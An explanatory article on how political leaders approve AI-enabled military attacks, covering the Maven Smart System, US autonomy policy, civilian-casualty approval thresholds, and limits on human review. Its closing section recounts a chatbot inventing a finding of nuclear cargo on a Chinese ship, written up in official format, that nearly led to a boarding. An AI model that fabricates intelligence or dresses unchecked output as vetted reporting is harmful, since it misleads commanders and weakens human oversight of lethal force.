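# Political approval of AI-enabled military attacks

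## The decisions behind an AI-enabled attack

Political authorisation is a decision by a head of state, head of government or minister that an attack may take place, and within what limits. In an AI-enabled attack, artificial intelligence helps to find, rank or select targets, match weapons to them, or guide the weapons. Leaders now authorise such attacks on a large scale. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used a software platform called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A leader who spent one minute reading the file on each target would have needed about 17 hours.

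An attack requires at least three decisions, and different people usually make them. When a leader approves an attack whose targets software has found, or will select after launch, what the leader has approved depends on which of these decisions the leader made.

### Three decisions

The decision to attack settles whether to use force at all. Heads of state or government make it, often with a cabinet. In NATO, it belongs to the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

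Once that decision is made, the limits define which kinds of target forces may hit, in what area, for how long, with which weapons, and with how many expected civilian deaths. Political leaders approve the limits, usually from drafts by the defence ministry and the military command. Much of this is written into the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when, against what and how troops may use force. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, the Council approves both the rules of engagement and the "target sets", which are groups of targets rather than single objects.

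The strike decision is whether to attack a particular target now. It is normally made by a commander or by someone acting under delegation, which is authority to use force within stated limits. A superior grants this authority to a subordinate in advance or builds it into a system's settings. A few targets go back to ministers for approval because a mistake would do diplomatic damage.

Targeting starts well before anyone uses force, although laypeople usually take the word to mean the final act, the missile hitting the building, as RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) points out. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a framework from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compares the process to an iceberg, with the weapon's launch as the visible tip. It applies the humanitarian law of armed conflict (necessity, distinction between fighters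 and civilians, proportionality, precautions) to guidance and objectives as well as to the strike, so a minister who sets the limits cannot leave legal compliance to the pilot alone.

### From the order to the strike

A hypothetical order shows how the decisions pass from one person to another. A neighbouring state has been firing missiles at a country's cities, and the head of government orders the air force to destroy the launchers. The cabinet limits the strikes to launchers, their depots and their command posts within 300 kilometres of the border, for ten days. The defence minister must personally approve any strike that staff expect to kill more than five civilians. Five is therefore an approval threshold, a value above which a strike must go to a higher authority.

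AI may shape an order to attack before political leaders issue it. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) note that AI already influences decisions to go to war indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They also expect systems that predict an adversary's moves or recommend a response to contribute directly, and call this "imminent and inevitable". This forecast rests on reported trials and technology companies' promises, and they cite no case in which a government went to war on a machine's advice.

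The defence minister and the chief of defence turn the cabinet's words into a directive and rules of engagement. These documents have to define "depots" clearly enough for a targeting officer to apply the term, including whether it covers a civilian warehouse where the enemy parked missile trailers last spring. Whoever drafts the definition decides some of the limits, perhaps without the cabinet knowing.

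The theatre commander then starts a targeting cycle. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, the commander sets priorities, lists the actions that forces may take, and names anyone who may validate targets or approve the target list in the commander's place. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a "weaponeer" then matches munitions to targets and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which the operations staff turn into orders for air units.

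The American cycle for planned air strikes takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) divide it into four stages in *Beyond Targeting*: guidance from 72 to 60 hours before the first sorties, target development from 60 to 36, matching weapons and aircraft to targets from 48 to 18, and writing the tasking order from 18 to 12. They think AI could shorten every stage but the first, since staffs still keep much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides. One of them saw General Tommy Franks get angry about the delay during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the three days also give staff time to notice that a building has changed hands.

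Most of the launchers in the invented order would never enter this timetable. Because they move, the air force would hunt them through dynamic targeting, a faster process for targets that turn up too late to plan for. They would not be on any list when the head of government signs. The depots, by contrast, may have been listed for years before the cabinet met, since US regional commands maintain target databases as part of their standing plans. The head of government would not have chosen the specific launchers or depots.

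Software can do some of the work at every stage below the cabinet. Computer-vision models detect vehicles in satellite and drone images. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, and its Lavender system ranks people as potential targets by a risk score derived from phone records, social-media links and changes of address. This account of Lavender comes from *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which relies mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Ranking algorithms match weapons to targets. In the last seconds of flight, onboard software can keep a drone on target after jamming has cut its link to the operator.

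The last person in the chain is a gunner, a pilot or a drone operator. Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, described to the defence publisher Janes one arrangement in which the platform sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, adds that the customer decides how much of the rest to automate, within legal bounds. The pilot's release is then the last human act before the strike, but it doesn't necessarily involve checking the target again.

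### How the Maven Smart System works

Maven puts most of these functions on one screen. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for the resulting platform. NATO (2026) announced in August that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

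A strike through the system starts with a shared map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. A user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes means of striking it and ranks them by measures including time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike in the same interface and watches the effect. CSIS based this outline largely on public demonstrations, so it describes the intended workflow and doesn't show how carefully analysts check the boxes under wartime load. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the system can automatically send target data and fire orders to artillery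 units once a person has approved the strike.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. They let an analyst question the data in ordinary English and can pick out patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work when the Iran war began. NDTV places Claude "at the heart" of Maven, but Defense One calls it an add-on that helps to coordinate other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Defense One's account fits the history better, since Maven's detection and data-fusion tools predate these models. However, a former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can help analysts to develop courses of action, and a commander may find it hard to distinguish a suggested course of action from a recommendation.

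The result is machine-speed targeting, in which software shortens steps that took people hours or days to just minutes or seconds. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original cell. Probasco reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

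CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it supports this with figures for speed and staffing and gives no error rates. Manson is less comfortable. She told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. The public evidence for the gain in speed is strong, but nobody outside the military can say whether accuracy changed.

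### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In an interview for Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, described the difference as one between AI "supporting" the chain from detection to strike and AI "controlling" it. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force.

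Two common labels describe the person's role. "Human in the loop" means that nothing is struck until a person acts, and "human on the loop" means that the system acts unless a person stops it. Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that actual control depends on the design, the deployment and the chance to intervene. The labels also don't cover what the person knows, so an officer who approves a target every four seconds still counts as in the loop.

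What Wood and colleagues call "last mile" autonomy falls between the two kinds of system. In one form, the weapon makes the final selection among objects that fit parameters its operators have set, as some anti-ship missiles do within a group of vessels. In another, the weapon takes over only when it loses contact with its operator. A reported Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 falls in this category because operators directed the drone to a petrol station and software apparently chose the object to hit.

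The distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons matters to a political approver because their errors occur at different times. Decision-support software can mislead people before they approve an attack, through how it frames a recommendation or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. A good reviewer can still catch that error before approval. An autonomous weapon's errors occur after approval, when only the limits placed on the weapon and any remaining means of recall can contain the damage.

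A leader's approval can cover several different things. A leader who signs a list of named targets has approved those objects, as staff and software described them. A leader who approves a category, such as "mobile launchers", has approved a rule, and other people later use software to decide which vehicles fit it. With an autonomous weapon, the leader has approved a target profile, an area and a period, and a sensor reading then determines what the weapon attacks. In the last two cases, a technical setting can matter politically. If an engineer lowers the score at which the software flags a truck as a launcher, more trucks fall under the order, even though its wording is unchanged.

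### What makes a review meaningful

UNIDIR records that states discussing autonomous weapons mostly agree that human control must mean more than the chance to abort at the last moment. For a review to be meaningful, the approver must have the information, time, understanding and power to stop a bad attack. These four conditions apply to the decision the approver is actually making. For example, a head of government who sets limits needs to know what those limits will allow, but does not need 1,000 target files. Each hypothetical case below fails one condition and meets the other three.

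A defence minister receives a list of 40 "command sites" with a map and a casualty estimate for each. She has a full day to review it, knows how the targeting software works and can delete any entry. The list does not show that the software nominated 31 of the sites from phone traffic alone, or that the newest image of one of them is three years old. She leaves that site on the list only because she lacks this information.

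Another minister gets 120 complete files, with images, dates, sources and the staff's doubts. They arrive 40 minutes before the aircraft must leave, which allows 20 seconds a file. He reads six and approves the rest unread, and more detail in the files would have made his position worse.

A leader can also misunderstand the information without noticing. A president might have a whole evening to consider one target, with an accurate file that gives the software's score for a building as 0.92. He takes this to mean a 92 per cent chance that the building is a missile workshop. But the score measures only how closely the roof resembles workshop roofs in the training images, not who works inside or whether the workshop closed last year. An adviser could have explained this in two minutes, but the president did not realise there was anything to ask. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018)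 counts political leaders among the groups that seem to know little about how targeting works, and they can miss this gap in their knowledge when a score looks precise.

A leader can have the formal power to refuse an attack without being able to use it in practice. Suppose a prime minister realises, in time to act, that two "independent" sources for a target are the same intercepted call. She can reject the attack only as a package of 60 targets, which includes strikes on enemy air defences that threaten allied crews already in the air. Since nobody has built a way to remove one target and keep the other 59, she approves all 60.

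## Deciding who must approve an attack

A constitution or statute usually names the person who may order an attack, but seldom the person who must approve a particular target. Governments settle that in directives, rules of engagement and operational orders. Most of these are secret, and a minister can change them within hours.

### Who may give the order

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Under Title 10 of the US Code, the president's orders go to the defence secretary and then to the head of a combatant command, such as Central Command, unless the president chooses a different route. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, advises and can pass on orders but commands no forces. A go order, the final political order to start a planned attack, therefore needs no cabinet vote or second signature, whatever war powers Congress holds.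 Commanders also have a standing right to defend their own units without asking Washington.

In the United Kingdom, the power to use force is part of the royal prerogative, which ministers exercise in the monarch's name. No statute lists who must agree. In practice the prime minister decides with senior colleagues, and the defence secretary authorises the operation and delegates authority to commanders. Ministers followed this pattern before an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in August 2015. David Cameron told the House of Commons that senior members of the National Security Council had agreed to act if an opportunity arose, that the attorney general had confirmed a legal basis, and that the defence secretary had then authorised the operation. The ministers gave their approval before anyone knew when or where the strike would happen.

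Under Israel's Basic Law on the government, the state may start a war only by a collective decision of the government, or of the security cabinet, a committee of ministers acting on its behalf. The security cabinet made such a decision on 8 October 2023, the day after the Hamas attack, and approved "significant military steps". The Basic Law on the army puts the chief of the general staff under the government's authority and subordinates him to the defence minister, but it does not specify which targets either of them must review.

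Russia's constitution makes the president supreme commander-in-chief, and the upper house of parliament decides whether he may use the armed forces abroad. On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the upper house passed a resolution that let the president decide whether to attack and set the size of the force, its tasks, the area and the duration.

None of these texts mentions AI, but they determine how many people can object to an AI-enabled attack. An Israeli minister who doubts a plan can argue against it before the vote, whereas an American defence secretary with the same doubts can only try to persuade the president, or resign.

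### What sends a target up or down

After the decision to attack, armed forces sort targets by how much trouble a mistake would cause. American doctrine has a separate review for "sensitive" targets, which commanders must refer to the defence secretary or the president. Four properties usually determine how senior the approver must be, and any one of them is enough to require approval from a higher level.

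Who must approve an attack depends partly on the kind of target. An attack on a tank in a field rarely needs a minister's approval, while an attack on a head of state, a dam or a religious site often does.

Where a strike happens can matter as much in deciding who must approve it. In 2013 Barack Obama issued guidance for strikes outside active war zones. It required "near certainty" that no civilian would die, and proposals went to the president if the agencies disagreed or the target was an American. Donald Trump loosened these rules in 2017 and Joe Biden tightened them in 2022. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had given commanders wider latitude again. The statute on the chain of command did not change during this period.

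The weapon also affects who must approve an attack, though less than one might expect. In April 2017, US commanders bombed a cave complex in Afghanistan with the largest conventional bomb the US had ever used in combat, under authority they already held. But only the president may order the use of a nuclear weapon.

The fourth property is the number of civilians the strike will probably kill. US staff work this out in steps. They identify the target and the civilian buildings around it, choose a weapon, and compare the reach of its blast with the distance to those buildings. If the blast would reach them, staff try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, another angle or another hour. They estimate how many people would be inside only if civilians are still at risk, and they base the estimate on the type of building, its size and the time of day.

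Under the invented order described earlier, the defence minister must approve any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. One possible target is a depot beside an apartment building. About 40 people are in the exposed part of the building at night and eight at midday, and staff expect a strike to kill half of those present. A night strike would be expected to kill 20 people, so it would need the minister's approval. A midday strike would be expected to kill four, so a commander could approve it. Moving the attack to midday should save 16 lives, which is the purpose of the threshold. But the minister would then never hear about the building, and the estimate of four deaths depends on a table of how many residents are out at noon.

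### Iraq in 2003 and Gaza in 2023

The best-known American threshold dates from the invasion of Iraq, when air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. According to a *New York Times* report of July 2003, based on a briefing by the commander of the air war, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on the targeting of Iraqi leaders at the Pentagon, later gave the same number in public, although he placed the limit at 30 rather than above it. The threshold is therefore well attested, but the approval record rests on the one newspaper report.

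The secretary's record of approving 50 out of 50 proposals could mean that he signs whatever arrives. It could also mean that planners expect hard questions from him, so they drop weak proposals and redesign others, and those that reach him deserve approval. To find out which, an investigator would need to know how many proposals staff withdrew or changed before submission, what questions the secretary's office sent back, and how long he spent on each file. A cluster of estimates at 28 or 29 would suggest that planners were adjusting the numbers to avoid the review.

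There is some evidence that the review missed how likely a strike was to kill its target. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war on the ground, found that all 50 of the strikes the US acknowledged making on Iraqi leaders failed to kill their intended targets. Many relied on intercepted satellite phones, whose position was known only to within about 100 metres. These may not be the same 50 strikes that Rumsfeld approved, though strikes on leaders in residential districts are the kind that would cross the threshold. A civilian-death estimate predicts how many bystanders a bomb will kill if it lands where planners intend, so it can be accurate even if the target has already left the house.

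Even if it never leads to a refusal, an approval threshold slows the most dangerous strikes, attaches a politician's name to them, and gives planners a reason to look for a less harmful method. It also means that every strike below the threshold can go ahead without political attention. Under the Iraq rule, 100 strikes with an estimate of 29 civilian deaths each could have killed 2,900 civilians without the secretary's approval, while a single strike with an estimate of 31 required it. This gap mattered less when staffs took days to prepare a target.

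In October 2023, Israel raised the limit on how many civilians its officers could put at risk in a strike, while its supply of targets was also growing. A *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024 found that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The order also covered ordinary fighters whom the military had previously not thought worth such a risk. For strikes on a few senior commanders, the leadership accepted danger to more than 100 civilians.

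The newspaper based this on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. That April, the Israeli magazine *+972* had reported a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, citing intelligence officers who had worked with the Lavender system. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had continued to follow the law. The limit of 20 is therefore well supported, but it is harder to establish how many deaths resulted from the new limit, how many from the software, and how many from the scale of the war.

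Israel also briefly had a cumulative limit, which the Iraq rule lacked. According to the same investigation, an order of 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger in one day at 500, and the military dropped this cap two days later. A daily total is crude, and officers may treat it as an allowance to use up. But when software can supply hundreds of targets a day, a political leader needs some kind of running total to see what the individual approvals add up to.

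### Approving a weapon instead of an attack

Unlike a threshold for strikes, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, governs the approval of the weapons themselves, years earlier. The text now public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before forces receive it for use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Neither the president nor the defence secretary has to sign.

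The reviewers examine the design, the test results, the training and the legal review. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request more input from an operator. They do not see the targets it will later strike. A commander who launches the weapon in a war needs whatever approval the rules of engagement require at the time, and the directive does not require additional approval for each attack.

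Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and the missile chooses among them, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review. If the operator sends the missile to look for any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous, because a tank model is a class of targets, not a specific group.

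Several kinds of system do not need the senior review. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software seems to fall into the latter group, although it can influence far more strikes than any single drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing categories. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

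An approval covers a weapon for the uses that the reviewers considered. Suppose they approved a drone to hunt air-defence radars in open desert, and two years later a commander wants to use it in a port city. If the surroundings or likely targets differ substantially from those originally considered, the drone needs a new review. Somebody must notice the difference and decide whether it is substantial, and in wartime that person may work for the commander who wants to use the drone.

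The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is less restrictive than it sounds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, it means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can assess the situation, decide to launch, and then let the weapon operate without a human in the loop. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

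### The rules the Pentagon is rewriting

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the defence secretary to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The revision must keep AI adoption deliberate and leave command relationships and authority over operations intact. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for Americans' privacy and civil liberties at every level of command. It does not require a person to approve each strike.

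Two of the memorandum's definitions are relevant to that omission. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control, which on a natural reading excludes machines. But it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human-on-the-loop weapon could meet that standard, as long as an identifiable person is accountable for it.

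Outside readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more custodial stance after a year of deregulation. The privacy group EPIC drew the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring said in a 12 June client alert that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The wording on testing and accountability supports Klare, while the instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers" and the withdrawal of the previous administration's AI memorandum support EPIC. The revised directive would have shown which reading was more accurate.

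The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so their members should know whether it has changed. Someone designing an approval process today has to work from the January 2023 text, the latest one available, and expect it to change.

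The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the new edition and reported its contents in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting says humans initiate actions in today's systems and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds them responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use.

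When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter and the official's statement can both be true, since the chapter is about the future and the statement is about the present. But the statement is a weaker assurance than it appears, because it does not define a critical operational decision. If launching a weapon counts as one but the weapon's later choice of target doesn't, a human could be in the loop for every critical decision while machines select the targets. Legislators could test the assurance by asking for a list of the decisions it covers.

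The Pentagon is also reorganising to field such weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with the technology. The department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and keep adapting them. That mission does not give it authority over strikes, which would remain with the regional commanders unless the president changed the chain of command.

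The legal basis for the new command is in dispute. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019, but that the special budget and purchasing powers would probably need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress was uncertain. The officials planning the command have a fallback, since their memo notes that the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

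### Britain and the selection of targets

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set by people before it is used, such as where it can operate or what it can target. The government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

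The debate about relaxing human selection of targets concerns that second form of control. Supporters of a change can cite the government's own plans. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors to weapons across all the services. A person who must pick every target may become the slowest part of that web. A House of Lords committee was more cautious in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). It asked the government to define autonomous weapons and to keep human control throughout a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt a definition.

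Under the policy's flexible wording, Britain could let software select targets without formally abandoning human involvement. For example, a minister could approve a target profile, a drone could choose a vehicle three days later, and the ministry could describe the minister's approval as the human involvement. Whether this meets the four conditions of a meaningful review depends on whether anyone told the minister what else the profile might match.

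### Whether a supplier may set limits

An AI supplier, as well as American ministers and officers, has tried to decide what military AI may do. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose Claude model was running on classified networks, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and refused to remove those safeguards.

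On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. The designation is meant to protect national-security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. AP reported that Anthropic sued. The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. It requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

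The government argues that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's chief executive. In its view, a supplier that could switch off a system during a war would hold a veto over an attack that elected leaders had approved, and soldiers would bear the risk. The government also says existing law already limits what the military may do.

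Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A manufacturer may know of failures that a customer has not seen, and limits on use are normal for other dangerous equipment. Contract terms also differ from a supplier's ability to switch the product off, because the buyer knows the terms in advance and can choose another supplier.

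Both sides have a point about the attack itself. A hidden means of disabling a system would undermine political control, because a leader who ordered an attack could not know whether it would be carried out. But allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision on autonomous weapons to the department's own policies, and Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after review. A leader can reject a supplier's veto and still require the supplier to share its test results and warnings.

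### No treaty from Geneva

International law does not settle the question either. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

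The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of the year. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

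About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. For at least two more years, autonomous weapons will therefore have no dedicated treaty and will fall under the humanitarian law that covers every attack. A treaty would not cover decision-support software, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons.

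### Speed and fixed human approval

People who want faster approval point to the harm that waiting can do. In the invented order, a mobile launcher that has fired at a city may drive away within minutes. If a minister has not approved the strike by then, the crew can reload and fire again. Civilians on the defending side die because of that delay, but the casualty estimate for the strike would not include them. An enemy that lets its machines act sooner would gain from every pause, and jamming can cut the link to the person who is supposed to approve. The *Defense Primer* gives the need to operate without reliable communications as a main reason to want autonomous weapons.

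AI could also improve some approvals. The targeting experts cited by Bloomberg hope for automatic checks against public maps, which might flag a building that has become a school. Software that matches weapons to targets faster could leave more time for a person to review the result, if the command allows it.

Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo covers defences against drones and doesn't change the rules for using those defences in operations, so it doesn't speed up approval of strikes. Weighing the risk of delay would still be sound for strikes. But if officials had to explain refusing a strike, they would need to explain approving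 one too, because otherwise they would have a reason to approve.

Defenders of fixed human approval argue that a person can notice circumstances that a target profile may leave out. Those circumstances matter when telling civilians from fighters and when weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. For example, a truck that resembles a launcher may be carrying pipes to a village. A named person who can refuse also gives investigators and victims' families someone to question. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but he told a conference this year that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported.

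Machine speed also lets a fault cause more errors before anyone notices it. The US Army's goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a fault that affects one decision in 100 would produce ten bad decisions in the first hour, possibly before anybody had examined the first strike. A human reviewer might make the same errors, but would make them over days, giving someone else time to find the fault.

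Supporters of each position tend to overlook a drawback. Fixed approval works only if it also limits the number of attacks, because a minister with 20 seconds for each file can do little more than sign it. If a human must really approve every target, some valid targets will escape. Faster approval requires proof that the software is accurate against the targets, weather and deceptions of the current war, and the public record so far contains no such proof.

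The disagreement narrows when particular targets are considered. A depot that has been on a target list for six years will still be there tomorrow, so the risk of losing the target is no reason to skip human review. The case for giving authority in advance, within a small area and for a short time, is much stronger for a launcher preparing to fire. Suspected fighters are a harder case because they can move away, as launchers can, but software can mistake a relative or neighbour for them. If a government writes one approval rule for all three, the rule will be too slow for launchers or too loose for suspected fighters.

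## Checking the intelligence and targets that AI supplies

A political leader who approves an attack rarely sees the evidence for it, such as an intercepted call, satellite image or shipping document. The leader reads a summary that staff have condensed from other summaries, and staff often cut the doubts first. This problem is older than AI, but AI can make it worse. A chatbot can invent a fact and state it in faultless official prose, and a targeting platform can show a ten-year-old record on the same screen as that morning's drone video.

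### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that the claim came from a chatbot's error.

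The sources for these reports are all anonymous. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Some retellings, such as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, attribute all three claims to all four people. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. The outline is credible because four people gave it, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them saw the events themselves.

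The error began with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess that intelligence. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. A manifest is weak evidence for such a finding, because ordinary factories also buy the vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium that nuclear programmes buy.

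Accounts differ on how the classified material reached the chatbot. Ynet describes a system that combined the two kinds of information itself, but *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, reports that the analyst entered the mixture. If the chatbot searched government databases, it was presumably a government tool, and its logs should show what it retrieved. If the analyst pasted the material in, the tool could have been commercial, and the analyst may also have leaked secrets. CNN could not establish which kind of tool it was, but a former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools are mostly commercial ones with cosmetic changes.

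The analyst then had AI write up the conclusion in the military's usual reporting format, which may have done as much damage as the first step. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format, as Ynet points out, because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. An analyst who fills in the source line by hand may also notice that there is no source to list. Software can produce the format without anyone weighing the sources or noticing that one is missing.

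The report then circulated as ordinary intelligence. Commanders treated it as accurate and began to prepare the boarding, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Anyone who received it at this stage could reasonably assume that someone had already checked the cargo. If other offices had quoted the report in their own summaries, a minister might have seen three documents that agreed and mistaken them for three independent sources.

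Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

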